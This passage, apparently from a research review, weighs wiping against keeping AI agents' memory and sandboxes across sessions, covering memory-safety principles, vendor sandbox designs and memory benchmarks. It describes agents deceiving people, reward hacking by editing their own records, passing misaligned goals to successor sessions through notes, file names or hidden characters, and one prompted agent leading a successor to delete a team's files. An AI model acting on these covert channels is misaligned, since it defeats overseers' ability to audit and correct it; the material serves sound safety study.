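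Cohen and colleagues prove that, as β approaches 0, the agent's probability of eventually settling for good on harmless models approaches 1. In a harmless model, the outside effects of the agent's current actions cannot change its current rewards. The proof assumes that the true world is among the models the agent considers, that accurate but harmful models need more memory, and that nobody has tampered with the computer. The memory assumption has only indirect support, from a comparison of learning programs in which the better ones used more memory in larger environments. The theorem describes the long run, and the paper offers only informal arguments about the period before the agent settles.

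BoMAI remembers every episode, so an enormous amount of information can pass from one episode to the next, but it has no reason to use that information for anything beyond the current episode. An agent in a throwaway sandbox may instead have an aim that extends beyond the sandbox's lifetime and no file that will last that long. Such an agent has a reason to look for another way to pass information on, and wiping works only until the agent finds one. An agent without long-term aims has no reason to look, though it may still leave traces by accident.

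Removing the motive also has drawbacks. If Monday's instance in the billing project optimized only for Monday's score, it would have no incentive to leave a note for Tuesday's instance. The company could grade the note on Monday as part of the work, but it would then get notes that look good on Monday, whether or not they help on Tuesday. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in BoMAI, which has an incentive to give correct answers only to the extent that the operator can recognize them as correct.

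The theorem concerns BoMAI's way of choosing actions, and developers train language models quite differently. Researchers have to test whether a particular model acts on aims that extend beyond its session, for example by giving it a chance to leave something for a successor.

### Records that agents may not rewrite

DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, assumes that agents will get memory and considers how to make it safe. Episodic memory is memory of particular events the agent took part in. DeChant argues that it would help an agent keep up a complicated deception, which requires keeping track of both what it did and what it told people. An agent might also learn when safety audits usually happen and what they cover. Other failures would need no bad intent. A household robot might see its owner borrow sugar from a neighbour, miss the part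 where the owner asked permission, and later walk into the neighbour's apartment by itself.

DeChant cites one experiment in which GPT-4 deceived people roughly three times as often when it had a scratchpad for its reasoning. This result is weak evidence about memory across sessions, because a scratchpad also gives a model room to think within a session.

DeChant proposes four principles:

1. People should be able to interpret an agent's memories, either by reading them directly or through accurate summaries and answers to questions.
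2. Users should be able to add and delete memories, for example to protect their privacy or to stop an agent from repeating a bad plan.
3. Memories should sit in a separate store that users can detach from the rest of the system, because researchers cannot yet reliably remove information from a model's weights.
4. Agents should not be able to add, delete or change their own memories.

DeChant bases the fourth principle on accuracy and the risk of *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score without doing the intended work. If an agent reports its performance from memory and its reward depends on the report, it could get more reward by altering the memory than by working better.

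The accuracy concern has some experimental support. In Guo and Guo's permissions test, a small model that kept rewriting its own ledger lost most of the entries that mattered. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a related fault, in which repeated summarizing turns a user's mild preference into a strong one until the agent acts against what the user wanted. That example is only an illustration, but the paper also proposes measuring such drift by converting the current memory and a trusted record into numerical form and taking the distance between them. DeChant's reward-hacking argument is still conceptual, though researchers could test it by giving some agents permission to edit the records that determine their scores.

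The fourth principle prevents tampering more than it prevents communication. If agents can't add memories, the software around them has to record events, and an agent's actions shape that record. For example, if the log includes the names of the files an agent creates, the agent can write to its successors by choosing those names. A log that no agent can edit may therefore pass on far more than a wiped folder. A read-only mount whose contents the operator has chosen in advance is stricter, because nothing a session does gets into it.

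DeChant also notes a tension between the second and fourth principles, since memories must be easy for users to change but impossible for agents to change. This could be difficult when an agent works on its user's computer with the user's permissions.

DeChant makes one point in favour of withholding memory. An agent with internet access can look up almost any public fact, but its own past actions are not normally public, so they are the easiest information to keep from it. This stops being true if agents can publish notes about what they did.

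Another objection to wiping is that it destroys evidence. Investigators need an accurate history of what an agent did before they can explain why, and nobody can watch every step of a long task. In the billing example, the manual for getting around the company's checks is also the best evidence of how the trick spread. A nightly wipe would destroy it, and new instances might then keep rediscovering the trick without anyone noticing a pattern.

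This is a good objection to destroying the only copy. An operator can avoid the problem by copying the workspace to an archive that later instances can't read, and then wiping the original. The archive takes up storage and keeps private data that users may want deleted. A log of the agent's commands would take up less space but might be incomplete, because programs can change files without displaying what they changed.

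### Aims that spread through notes

Instances could use memory to pass on aims as well as knowledge. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (2025) considers a model that behaves well almost all the time. In its example, one instance comes to dislike how the developer treats AI systems, and occasionally leaves a note that inclines later instances to do something about it secretly. If enough of them adopt this aim, it becomes common in deployment even though it was rare when the developer tested the model. The post calls this *memetic spread* and argues that long-term aims that involve gaining influence are especially likely to spread, because an instance with such an aim has a reason to win over later ones.

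An aim that passes between sessions through the traces they leave can spread like an infection. Suppose, for illustration, that each affected session passes the aim to an average of 1.2 later sessions. After 30 rounds, one case has become about 237. If wiping stops a third of these handovers, the average falls to 0.8, and one case leads to about five in total before the chain dies out. Even incomplete wiping could therefore contain an aim that spreads only through traces, though it would do less against one that instances keep arriving at independently.

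Herd describes a subtler route, in which new beliefs change how an agent applies the values it already has. An agent trained to be helpful and honest towards people would act very differently if it stored the conclusion that AI agents are people too. Herd thinks it would be difficult to block this harmful kind of learning and keep the useful kind, such as learning where the company files its reports, because both use the same memory system. Herd suggests that researchers could already study the effect by letting simple agents form beliefs in text-based virtual worlds.

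Experiments show that stored notes can change behaviour where they shouldn't. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models memories of preferences such as impatience or concern about cost, then tested the models in 105 professional scenarios where those preferences did not apply. The models chose worse settings for their software tools at rates of 0.38 to 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 when the memories were neutral. The researchers wrote the memories themselves, so the result supports the claim that memory can shift an agent's behaviour, but not that agents will develop dangerous aims and pass them on.

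In comments on Redwood's post, a sceptic questioned whether dangerous aims would be the ones to spread. Training selects among a model's tendencies much more intensely than the survival of notes does, so if training has not produced a model that schemes for power, notes probably won't either. Long-term aims would also spread more slowly. If notes survive according to how well projects turn out after six months, selection happens only twice a year, whereas a note that helps with today's task can spread every day. The sceptic expected sloppy work and tricks for passing tests to spread first. The billing instances' manual is an example of such tricks.

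A defender of the argument replied that a dangerous aim doesn't have to win that contest from scratch, because it might come from an unusually ambitious assignment or from an instance's reflection on its values. The defender added that work done in training has almost no effect beyond the training episode, while work done for a customer lasts and later instances build on it, so an instance working for a customer has more reason to think about its project's future. The sceptic accepted that long-term thinking comes more naturally in real use, but still expected text notes to be mostly harmless.

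The defender's reply supports wiping in one respect, because deleting work after each task makes real use more like training. But customers pay for work that lasts, so an operator can delete only part of it.

In its post, Redwood Research lists periodic deletion, separate memory banks and instances without memory as possible countermeasures, but it expects three other measures to remove much of the risk with little effort. These are asking the model to help find the problem, repeating safety audits while the model is in use, and monitoring the other copies with one that has no access to the shared memory. It warns that this monitor may miss bad actions because it lacks the context to recognize them. Redwood also calls the whole risk "currently speculative".

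*Will AI systems drift into misalignment?* gives a reason to delete agents' memories rather than correct the agents. In its scenario, developers keep correcting agents whose behaviour drifts as their memories grow. Each correction works a little less well, and more and more of the remaining agents have faults that nobody can detect. Developers could delete the memories without detecting a fault first. The scenario is a thought experiment and leaves open how quickly such drift would happen.

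Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* (2026) returned to the argument a year later. It called the spread of misalignment during use the most plausible near-term way for a model to become consistently hostile to its developers, though still quite unlikely with the models of the time. Its main example was Grok, xAI's chatbot, which for a time often called itself MechaHitler on the social network X. The post treated this as a trait that spread through the internet, which wiping sandboxes would not have stopped.

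The post also reviewed what AI companies had published about the risks of their recent models. Only Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos explicitly discussed this kind of spread. Anthropic was not worried, mainly because it judged the model not good enough at planning and carrying out long schemes unnoticed. The post largely endorsed this reasoning but predicted that it would soon stop holding as models improved.

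### Closing one store and leaving another open

According to the 2026 post, a model without its own memory can still pick up bad aims from shared codebases, system prompts and files. A rule that covers only one store may therefore just move the traces to another. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) tested this directly with pairs of sessions.

In the first session, the researchers prompted an agent with an unwanted goal that it could not achieve in that session. In the second, an agent had an ordinary prompt, an unrelated task, and the permissions that the first agent had lacked. It could also read what the first agent had saved. The researchers counted a success only if the first agent passed on its goal and the second carried it out.

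In one scenario, the first agent could read files but not delete them. It saved a note saying that a folder was dangerous and should be deleted. The second agent, whose user had asked only for a routine commit, found the folder and deleted it, along with the team's only copy of its operating instructions. The limit on the first agent only delayed the deletion until an agent with more permissions ran.

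The main comparison covered 156 combinations of scenario and model. Without any defence, the unwanted goal was passed on in 71% of runs. An AI auditor that checked the memories reduced this to 34%. Removing the memory tool reduced it to 11%, and the agents in those runs used ordinary files instead. When the first agent's prompt contained no unwanted goal, none was passed on.

Removing the memory tool therefore prevented about 85% of the successes, even though agents could still leave files. The first agents wrote the goal to a file in 74% of sessions, so most of the protection must have come from successors that didn't find the file or didn't act on it. The software loads a memory tool's contents into every session automatically, but a successor has to find a file itself. This protection could shrink if successors routinely search the folders where earlier agents leave notes, as many developers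 instruct them to do.

Das and colleagues gave the agents bad aims, so their figures do not show how often agents would have such aims without prompting. Some of the prompts also hinted that the agent should pass its goal on. Others described only the agent's character and values, without explicitly telling it to pursue a bad goal or pass one on. With these, 18% of runs succeeded, compared with 58% for the explicit prompts, but at least one of the character descriptions said that the agent keeps notes because it expects to meet similar environments again. Goals could also survive 100 sessions of unrelated work, so an operator can't count on old notes losing their effect as new ones accumulate.

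Wiping both the memory tool and the files would have closed both routes, though in ordinary use shared services may offer others. Researchers could extend the two-session test by giving the agents throwaway file systems but leaving one shared service open.

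## How agent products in use restrict what a run can leave

Commercial coding agents already combine throwaway machines with an open shared service, usually a code host such as GitHub. When a customer asks for a fix, the provider starts a fresh computer, copies the customer's code onto it and lets the agent work there. The result goes back to the code host. According to the makers' documentation in late 2026, the computer is usually discarded, but branches, conversation logs, memory files and setup caches often remain.

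Vendors use the word "session" differently. An Anthropic "cloud session" is a saved conversation that can continue on a second computer after the first is gone. In Cloudflare's documentation, a session is a separate command line inside one sandbox.

### How a sandbox discards or keeps files

A *container* is a group of programs that the operating system isolates from the rest of the machine, although they share its kernel, the core of the operating system. A *virtual machine* imitates a whole computer and runs its own kernel, which gives a program fewer ways to break out. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs each cloud session in a new virtual machine, according to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*. Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup* describes a new Linux container for each session on Managed Agents, a service for customers who build their own agents. The choice between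 the two affects a program's chances of escaping more than it affects what a run can leave behind, because an operator can delete or save the disk of either.

Sandboxes often store their files by *copy-on-write*. The starting files sit in a read-only layer that many sandboxes can share. When an agent changes a file, the system copies the affected data into a separate layer and changes the copy. In the billing project, that layer would hold the edited source file, the new test and the note. Deleting the layer quickly restores the original state, and saving it takes little space because it holds only the changes. The operator's settings determine whether the layer is deleted or saved.

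*Building Agents that Don't Break Themselves*, a blog post from the cloud company Fly.io, demonstrates a checkpoint restore on a Sprite, the company's virtual machine for agents. The user saved a checkpoint and asked an agent to clean up old database files and programs. The agent deleted the whole application folder, along with Python and Git. Restoring the checkpoint took about nine seconds. A restore also removes any notes written since the checkpoint and brings back those written before it.

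Other mechanisms limit where an agent can write. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two separate settings in Codex, the company's coding agent. The sandbox mode determines where Codex can write and whether it can reach the network, and the approval policy determines when it must ask a person before acting. In read-only mode, Codex can inspect a project but not edit it. In workspace-write mode, it can also change files in the project folder. Workspace-write mode protects the rest of the computer, but it still lets a run leave notes in the project folder, where a successor is most likely to find them.

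On a code host, an agent can similarly be limited to pushing to one branch, a separate line of changes that does not change the main version. Anthropic explains that in Claude Code's cloud sessions, a proxy outside the virtual machine holds the user's GitHub credentials and accepts pushes only to the current working branch. The agent cannot loosen this rule by editing files in its sandbox.

### One repair on three coding services

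Suppose the company gives Monday's billing repair to Codex cloud, which runs on OpenAI's computers. According to *Codex Cloud Environment Configuration* (Vaughan, 2026), Codex creates a container, checks out the code and runs a setup script that installs the necessary software. If a cached container exists, it runs a shorter maintenance script instead. It then saves the container's state for later tasks, applies the network rules and starts the agent. Because Codex saves the state before the agent starts work, the cache would not include Monday's note.

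Codex gives setup scripts full internet access, but according to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, the agent itself works offline unless the customer changes the setting. Codex also removes any configured secrets, such as passwords, before the agent starts. With these defaults, a run's work leaves the container mainly through its output, which OpenAI tells users to review together with the work log.

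GitHub's equivalent is Copilot cloud agent, formerly Copilot coding agent. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes an ephemeral environment that runs on GitHub Actions, the company's service for automated jobs. A firewall restricts the agent's internet access. The agent can reach only the repository it is working on and can push only to branches whose names begin with "copilot/", according to *Responsible use of GitHub Copilot coding agent on GitHub.com* from Microsoft, which owns GitHub. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* describes the agent's repository access as read-only. This applies to the main version of the code, since the agent can still write to its own branches.

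Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections* explains that a person decides whether the agent's changes become a pull request. If the pull request would trigger automated workflows, someone with write access has to approve them before they run. TechTarget's *New GitHub Copilot agent edges into DevOps* adds that the developer who asked for the pull request cannot approve it. But the agent pushes its branch before any of these approvals, so the half-finished repair is already on GitHub. A user can then ask for further changes by mentioning Copilot in a comment on the pull request, which lets Tuesday's instance continue from work that nobody has approved.

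GitHub also filters out characters that its website does not display, to reduce the risk that someone uses them to pass hidden instructions to the agent. The same filter could stop an agent from leaving a message that its successor could read but a human reviewer could not see.

A Claude Code cloud session starts with a fresh copy of the billing code from GitHub. The first time a customer uses an environment, Anthropic runs the setup script and takes a snapshot of the disk, and later sessions start from that snapshot. Anthropic rebuilds it after about seven days, or sooner if the customer changes the script or the permitted network hosts. Software that Claude installs during a session does not carry over to other sessions.

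When Claude reaches a stopping point, it pushes its branch so the user can review the changes, and the conversation stays open for more work. After a period of inactivity, Anthropic reclaims the virtual machine. If the user reopens the conversation, a new machine starts with the conversation history restored. Commands that were still running are lost, and the software notifies Claude which ones stopped.

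Tuesday's instance could therefore start from three positions. If the company reopens Monday's conversation, the instance receives the history even if Monday's instance wrote no note. If the company opens a new conversation on Monday's branch, the instance receives the committed code, test and note, but not the history. If the company starts from the main version and nobody has merged the branch, both rounding errors are still in the code.

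### Toolkits that leave the choice to the developer

OpenAI's sandbox agents are for developers who run the harness themselves. When a developer starts a run, the software first looks for a live sandbox to reuse, then a saved run to resume, then separately saved sandbox state. It creates a fresh workspace only if the developer has supplied none of these. A *manifest* lists what the fresh workspace should contain, such as files, repositories and mounted storage, and the developer can also fill it from a snapshot. Snapshots leave out mounted remote storage, so a note saved there would be missing from the snapshot but still available in the storage itself.

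Memory is optional in these agents, but once a developer turns it on, an agent reads old memories and writes new ones by default. When a sandbox session closes, the software extracts lessons from the conversation, merges them into memory files, and puts a summary of those files at the start of the next run, so an instance doesn't have to decide to leave a note. The files are stored in the workspace by default and disappear with it unless the developer keeps the sandbox, saves its state or puts the files in persistent storage.

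In Anthropic's Managed Agents, sessions share no ordinary files, but a developer can attach up to eight *memory stores*, which are collections of text documents that are stored outside the sandbox but appear in it as folders. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, each store is writable by default, and changes sync across all the sessions that share it. Two agents in separate containers can therefore exchange messages while both are running. The developer can instead make a store read-only, which Anthropic suggests for shared reference material, alongside a separate writable store for each session's own notes.

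By default, Managed Agents run shell commands without human approval. A developer can restrict network access to listed hosts or allow almost the whole internet. The list starts empty, but a single option allows access to a set of package registries and code hosts that includes npm, PyPI and GitHub.

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, lets a developer's program request a sandbox by name. A program that requests "billing-repair" on both days gets the same sandbox, which sleeps when idle and wakes on request. The disk's contents survive sleep only if the developer arranges for it. In April 2026, Cloudflare offered backups of chosen folders and was about to release snapshots of the whole disk. A program can also start several sandboxes from one snapshot, so four successors could each start with the same note. Separate command lines within one sandbox share files and processes, and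 Cloudflare warns that they are not a security boundary between users.

Fly.io's Sprites keep their disks while idle. The programmer Willison (2026) reports that a new Sprite is ready within a second or two because Fly.io holds a pool of unused machines. Willison had found that the company's ordinary machines could take up to about a minute. Customers can keep a Sprite permanently or throw it away, according to the Fly.io product page *Agents need their own computer*.

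Two projects by Fly.io staff made opposite choices about whether to keep a Sprite for later use. SpriteDoc, an internal troubleshooting agent, starts a Sprite when a session first needs to use files and deletes it when the session ends or has been idle for long enough. If someone revives the session later, SpriteDoc creates a new Sprite. The other project connects Sprites to Hermes, an open-source personal agent. It keeps one Sprite for each task and resumes it next time, with everything the agent installed still there. *Building Agents that Don't Break Themselves* attributes the difference to one configuration decision.

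Hermes also stops asking for approval of dangerous commands when it runs them in a Sprite, because they can no longer damage the user's own computer. That is reasonable, but it removes a human check while the Sprite's disk persists, so an agent has more freedom to leave things for its successors than it would in a throwaway sandbox.

| Product | Created for a task | Where the agent can write | Network access | What a later run can use | What disappears | What a person approves |
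|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex cloud | Container with a copy of the code | Its container | Off by default once the agent starts | Setup cache and accepted output | Secrets, before the agent starts; the next task gets a new container | The output, which OpenAI tells users to review |
| OpenAI sandbox agents | New workspace, unless the developer resumes an old one | Workspace and writable mounts | Depends on the sandbox provider | Live sandbox, saved state, snapshot or memory files | A temporary workspace that nobody saved | Whatever the developer requires |
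| Copilot cloud agent | Temporary environment on GitHub Actions | Its environment and "copilot/" branches | Firewalled | Branches, pull requests and comments | The environment | Triggered workflows and the pull request |
| Claude Code cloud sessions | Virtual machine with a copy of the code | Its machine and one branch | Listed hosts by default | Setup snapshot, branch and conversation history | The machine, after inactivity | The pushed changes, which the user can review |
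| Claude Managed Agents | Container | Its container and writable memory stores | Listed hosts or almost unrestricted | Memory stores and saved sessions | Container and session files, when the developer deletes the session | No shell commands by default |
| Cloudflare Sandboxes | Container, which the program requests by name | Its container | Rules in the developer's program | The same sandbox, backups or snapshots | Command-line state, after an idle restart | Whatever the developer requires |
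| Fly.io Sprites | Virtual machine | Its disk | The developer's network policy | Disk and checkpoints | Everything, when the customer destroys the Sprite | Whatever the developer requires |

### What outlives an ephemeral machine

Many of these machines are ephemeral, but the work done on them can outlast them. GitHub describes Copilot's environment as "ephemeral, firewalled", although the agent's purpose is to create branches and pull requests that last. Anthropic explains that a Claude Code machine exists for only one task, after which the new branch stays in the customer's repository.

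Setup caches are the least worrying leftovers, because both Codex and Claude Code save them before the agent starts. They can still contain an earlier agent's work if a customer merges that agent's change to a script that setup runs, because the next rebuild will run the changed script and save whatever it produces.

Some files in a repository influence a successor much more than an ordinary note does. Every Claude Code cloud session receives the repository's CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions, and settings that can run commands when a session starts. If a reviewer merges an agent's addition to either, later sessions will act on it without searching for it. In the two-session test by Das and colleagues, by contrast, successors had to find ordinary files themselves.

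Network rules have similar gaps. Claude Code's default list of allowed hosts includes package registries and the storage services of Amazon and Google. Most of these services require an account before they accept an upload, so an agent that can reach a host can't necessarily write to it. Even with network access set to "None", GitHub traffic passes through a separate proxy. Claude also stays connected to Anthropic's servers, and Anthropic warns that this connection may let data leave the machine.

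Several products hide credentials from the agent. Cloudflare's proxy adds them to outgoing requests, and SpriteDoc supplies the user's access token for one command at a time without writing it to the disk. This makes credentials hard to steal, but the agent can still act with the user's permissions while a command runs. SpriteDoc's commands operate on the user's real Fly.io resources, so the changes they make could remain after the Sprite is gone.

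In Managed Agents, a session becomes idle when it finishes its work, and its transcript remains until the developer deletes it, according to Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview*. Anthropic's *Session operations* explains that deleting a session removes its sandbox, its event log and the files it produced, but not its memory stores. To carry out wipe-after-task, the developer would have to clear those stores separately.

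Anthropic keeps earlier versions of a document in a memory store for 30 days after they were written, even if the document is deleted, and developers can retrieve them through its API. An agent sees only the current files in its folder unless someone has given it access to that API. This comes close to archiving evidence where successors cannot read it, though a developer who wants to keep it longer has to export it.

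### The commercial case for keeping the machine

In 2025 and 2026, some infrastructure companies began to promote environments that last. Cloudflare launched its sandboxes in June 2025 and announced snapshots the following spring. When Fly.io introduced Sprites in January 2026, Kurt Mackey wrote in a post that "ephemeral sandboxes are obsolete", as Willison reports. He acknowledged that Fly.io had itself promoted read-only sandboxes for years.

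The companies' two main reasons are the time it takes to set up a new machine and the loss of whatever the old one contained. Cloudflare compares an agent to a developer who closes a laptop while waiting for a code review and later resumes in the same place. Keeping the sandbox running would mean paying for an idle machine, and starting a new one would mean downloading the code and installing its dependencies again. In Cloudflare's example, it takes 30 seconds to start a sandbox, copy the JavaScript project axios and install its dependencies, but two seconds to restore a backup.

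Fly.io also argues that some jobs outlast the time limits on ordinary sandboxes. sysdesign-wiki's *Fly.io — Code And Let Live* (2026) quotes the company's example of an agent that built a documentation site by testing a programming interface one feature at a time. But according to the same passage, even a 99th-percentile run probably needs less than 15 minutes. By that estimate, a 15-minute limit would interrupt few runs.

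These arguments come from firms that sell persistence. *Turn And Face The Strange*, another Fly.io post, presents "computers for agents" as part of the company's new direction. Cloudflare's comparison covers one project, and Fly.io's nine-second restore is one demonstration, so neither shows how much time a typical customer would save.

Some users report much longer waits. In *How to properly utilize Codex VM cache*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer describes a setup that often takes 13 minutes or more, including five to ten minutes to build a file for checking the code. Even with Codex's caching, a change of a few lines took 15 minutes. At 13 minutes each, the setups for ten tasks would take over two hours, while Cloudflare's 28-second saving would total less than five minutes over ten tasks.

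Fast machine creation does not solve this problem by itself. A Sprites user reports in *Notes from experimenting with sprites.dev* that creating a Sprite is quick but preparing the project takes more than ten minutes. The user wanted Fly.io to offer ready-made environments copied from a checkpoint. Vaughan (2026) estimates in *Codex Cloud Environments* that a well-organized Codex cache can cut start-up from minutes to seconds if the customer keeps the setup script stable and rarely changes environment variables, since each change invalidates the cache.

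Setup time is a good reason to save installed software but a weak reason to keep an agent's own files, because an operator can prepare a clean image once and start every session from it, as Codex and Claude Code already do. The loss of unfinished work is a stronger reason to keep those files, since a clean image cannot contain what an earlier instance discovered. The published timings do not measure that loss.

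### Defaults, settings and actual use

Product manuals describe defaults and available settings, but not what customers choose. A Codex customer can give the agent internet access, and a Claude Code customer can open the network to every domain. Organizations can also run Claude Code's cloud sessions on their own infrastructure, where Anthropic makes them responsible for isolation. Two companies that both report using "ephemeral Claude sandboxes" might therefore impose very different limits.

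Settings can also fail to do what the customer expects. In Classmethod's *What I learned from using Claude Code on the web for a bit*, a user notes that blocking the usual command for pushing code may not stop Claude from pushing, because the service automatically adds separate GitHub tools. Blocking every route would prevent the service from returning work as a branch, which is its normal purpose.

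A manual also does not show whether a limit holds when an agent tries to get around it. Anthropic tells developers not to rely on the model's behaviour as a security control, since an agent may try another method after a website blocks its request. An operator can test a particular setup by having one session leave a harmless marker everywhere it can write, ending that session, and having a new session look for the markers. This test would reveal forgotten memory stores and branches, but it could miss places the tester did not think to try.

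Past runs are harder to check because Anthropic keeps no version history for the environment settings in Managed Agents. It advises developers who change these settings often to keep their own records. Without such records, an investigator who finds a suspicious note may not be able to tell which hosts the agent could reach when it wrote the note.

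## Experiments comparing kept memory with a fresh start

To measure the effect of a clean start, researchers give the same model the same task twice, once with notes from earlier sessions and once without. Several groups have designed ways for a model to improve between tasks by keeping text while its weights stay fixed, as in *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (2025) and *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025). *ReasoningBank* (2025), which stores lessons from an agent's successes and failures, reported that these lessons consistently improved the agent's performance and reduced redundant exploration. Gains have been less consistent in tests from 2026, many of them on software repair.

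### Facts that a successor cannot easily find

Clearing notes does the most damage when they hold a fact that appears nowhere else. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) tests this case with a small software project that has two interchangeable login modules. The team has approved one of them, but nothing in the code shows which. One session records the decision, and a fresh session then has to pick a module. Over five repetitions, a frontier model and Anthropic's smaller Haiku both chose the unapproved module every time without the note and never with it. Agents without the note called the choice a tie and guessed, and the stronger model did no better because the answer wasn't in anything it could read.

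Other facts are in the code but take a long search to find. In *Stratum*, Sehgal and Panahandeh (2026) asked fresh agents to identify the file behind each of eight real bugs. Agents with notes that a different model had written in an earlier session identified the right file in 21 of 24 trials. Agents that relied on retrieval alone did so in 6 of 24, and their median token use was 4.5 times as high. The score didn't measure whether agents fixed the bugs. Successive instances therefore don't need identical weights to use their predecessors' notes, at least for something as simple as a pointer to a file.

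### Notes from earlier repairs

Most software repairs depend less on hidden facts. *MemDev-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested memory on past repairs to 12 real Python projects. The agent was Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open Chinese model. It worked through up to 35 earlier tasks from a project while a separate memory system took notes. The researchers then made the notes read-only and had the agent attempt a later task three times. They also blocked search engines and code-hosting sites. With open web access, the agent often found the published fix and solved 93% of the tasks instead of 73%, a much bigger difference than any memory system made.

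On 133 hard tasks, the agent solved 35.3% without notes. With notes from the longest histories, its success ranged from 35.3% to 42.6%, depending on which of five memory systems had written them. The best system, Claude-Mem, turned failure into success in 12.1% of attempts and success into failure in 4.8%. MemOS did each in 9.9% of attempts, for no net gain. On 50 tasks that the agent usually solved anyway, success fell from 94.0% without notes to just over 93% on average across the five systems.

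When Chen and colleagues added unrelated tasks to a history of related ones, the notes helped about as many attempts succeed as before but caused more to fail. On the usually solved tasks, the share of attempts that failed because of the notes rose from 2.5% to 3.7%. An operator who deletes notes on unrelated work may therefore lose little and prevent a few failures.

The researchers also tried giving the agent complete records of the earlier sessions instead of notes. The longest records raised success on the hard tasks to 39.6% and cut the average number of steps from 185 to 113. The agent searched and read less because the records preserved the order of inspections, failed attempts and test results, which short notes tend to drop. But the agent also had to process at least five times as much input text.

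*VibeMemBench* (2026) tested memory under favourable conditions, keeping only coding tasks on which a note from earlier work had already helped a reference model. The researchers gave the notes for these 111 tasks to five other models. Their success rates rose by 0 to 4.5 percentage points, and every 95% confidence interval included zero. All five took fewer steps with the notes.

Existing memory systems did worse when they had to write and select the notes themselves. In 11 of 12 pairings of a model with a memory system, the model did no better than without memory. One pairing was clearly harmful, with the success rate of the model GLM-5 falling from 55.0% to 49.5% when it used notes from the Mem0 system.

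This is partly because a note cannot raise a model's success on a task the model already solves every time. Even the preselected notes lowered success in about a quarter of those cases. The same note could also help a weaker model and harm a stronger one. On this evidence, a model loses little by starting fresh when it can already do the work. *VibeMemBench* left out the Claude and GPT models because of their cost, so it doesn't show how far this applies to them.

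The amount of text also mattered. On one task, a 334-line record reduced a model's successes from four out of four to none, while a one-line note left them at four. Deleting random lines from such long records recovered nearly as many successes as deleting the same number of lines of old instructions, which the researchers had first suspected of misleading the models. A tight limit on the size of a handover may therefore do less harm than it seems, and for some tasks it may help.

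### Standing instructions

Many projects keep standing instructions for agents in a CLAUDE.md file or AGENTS.md, its equivalent for other agents. More than 60,000 public code repositories contain such files, and agent developers recommend them. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues tested these files in *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) with four agents, including Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2. The agents attempted 300 established repair tasks and 138 new ones from less familiar projects.

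Files that the agents had generated lowered average success by 0.5% on the established tasks and 2% on the new ones, though neither change was statistically significant. They also raised the cost of running the agents by 20% and 23%, respectively. Files that developers had written improved success by 2.4%, which was also not statistically significant, and raised costs by up to 19%. The developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones.

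The agents followed the advice, running more tests, reading more files and using the recommended tools. But overviews of the project didn't help them reach the relevant code any sooner. A successor can make such an overview itself by reading the repository, so deleting the old one loses nothing that is hard to recover. On these figures, deleting it would also save about a sixth of the running cost.

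*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) also found no measurable effect on success in 288 runs with two agents. With only 17 tasks, the experiment would have missed even a 30-point effect more than 40% of the time. It did find one useful piece of advice, a warning that a project's full test suite takes over 20 minutes. With the warning always in its context, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and finished about 23% sooner. These differences came from five tasks and weren't statistically significant, but they are plausible, because an agent without the warning can learn how slow the tests are only by running them.

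### Notes that mislead

Notes can also make an agent fail at a task it would otherwise have solved. Chen and colleagues examined tasks that their agent had solved in all three runs without memory, and found 115 failures in which a note had visibly shaped the wrong decision. The most common mistake was to apply an old solution to the wrong part of the program, sometimes after the agent had found the right file. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) traced 52% of such failures to the agent following a stored item, most often a wrong one. It proposes linking each lesson to the evidence behind it. Agents with this kind of memory scored 10.7 points higher than agents with none, so poor results from existing systems do not show that notes cannot help.

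Agents sometimes have the right information and don't use it. In the hardest episodes of *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the software retrieved notes containing the correct, current value 55 times, but the agent acted on it only 30 times. In the same experiments, outdated records caused significant harm in one memory system.

*STALE* (2026) describes one case in which a memory system had stored both a user's old home in Seattle and new home in Austin. When the user asked about neighbourhood resources in a way that still assumed Seattle, the system ranked the old entry first and the most relevant Austin entry tenth. The answer began with advice about Seattle. A fresh start would have removed both the old address and the new one.

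Repeated rewriting does further damage. In one test in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), agents scored 76.6 when they kept the raw records of their experience, 50.0 when a model could only add to their notes, and 43.2 when it kept rewriting the notes in place. Guo and Guo's models lost information in a similar way when they rewrote their permission ledgers. If an operator discards something to keep memory reliable, these results favour discarding the rewritten summaries and keeping the raw records.

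| Test | Agent and tasks | What the agent kept | Success without it | Success with it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 133 hard tasks | Claude-Mem notes from up to 35 tasks | 35.3% | 42.6% | 185 steps without, 181 with |
| Chen and colleagues | Same agent, 50 usually solved tasks | Same kind of notes | 94.0% | 96.7% | 131 steps without, 127 with |
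| *VibeMemBench* | Kimi K2.7 Code, 111 tasks | One preselected note per task | 69.8% | 74.3% | 56 steps without, 54 with |
| *VibeMemBench* | GLM-5, 111 tasks | One note chosen by Mem0 | 55.0% | 49.5% | 77 steps without, 72 with |
| Khatri | Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, 15 tasks | Project's AGENTS.md | 53.3% | 55.6% | No significant change |
| Khatri | Codex with GPT-5.5, 17 tasks | Project's AGENTS.md | 58.8% | 56.9% | 32 tool calls either way |
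| Sehgal and Panahandeh | Fresh agent, 8 bugs | Another model's notes | 6 of 24 | 21 of 24 | Median tokens 4.5 times lower with notes |

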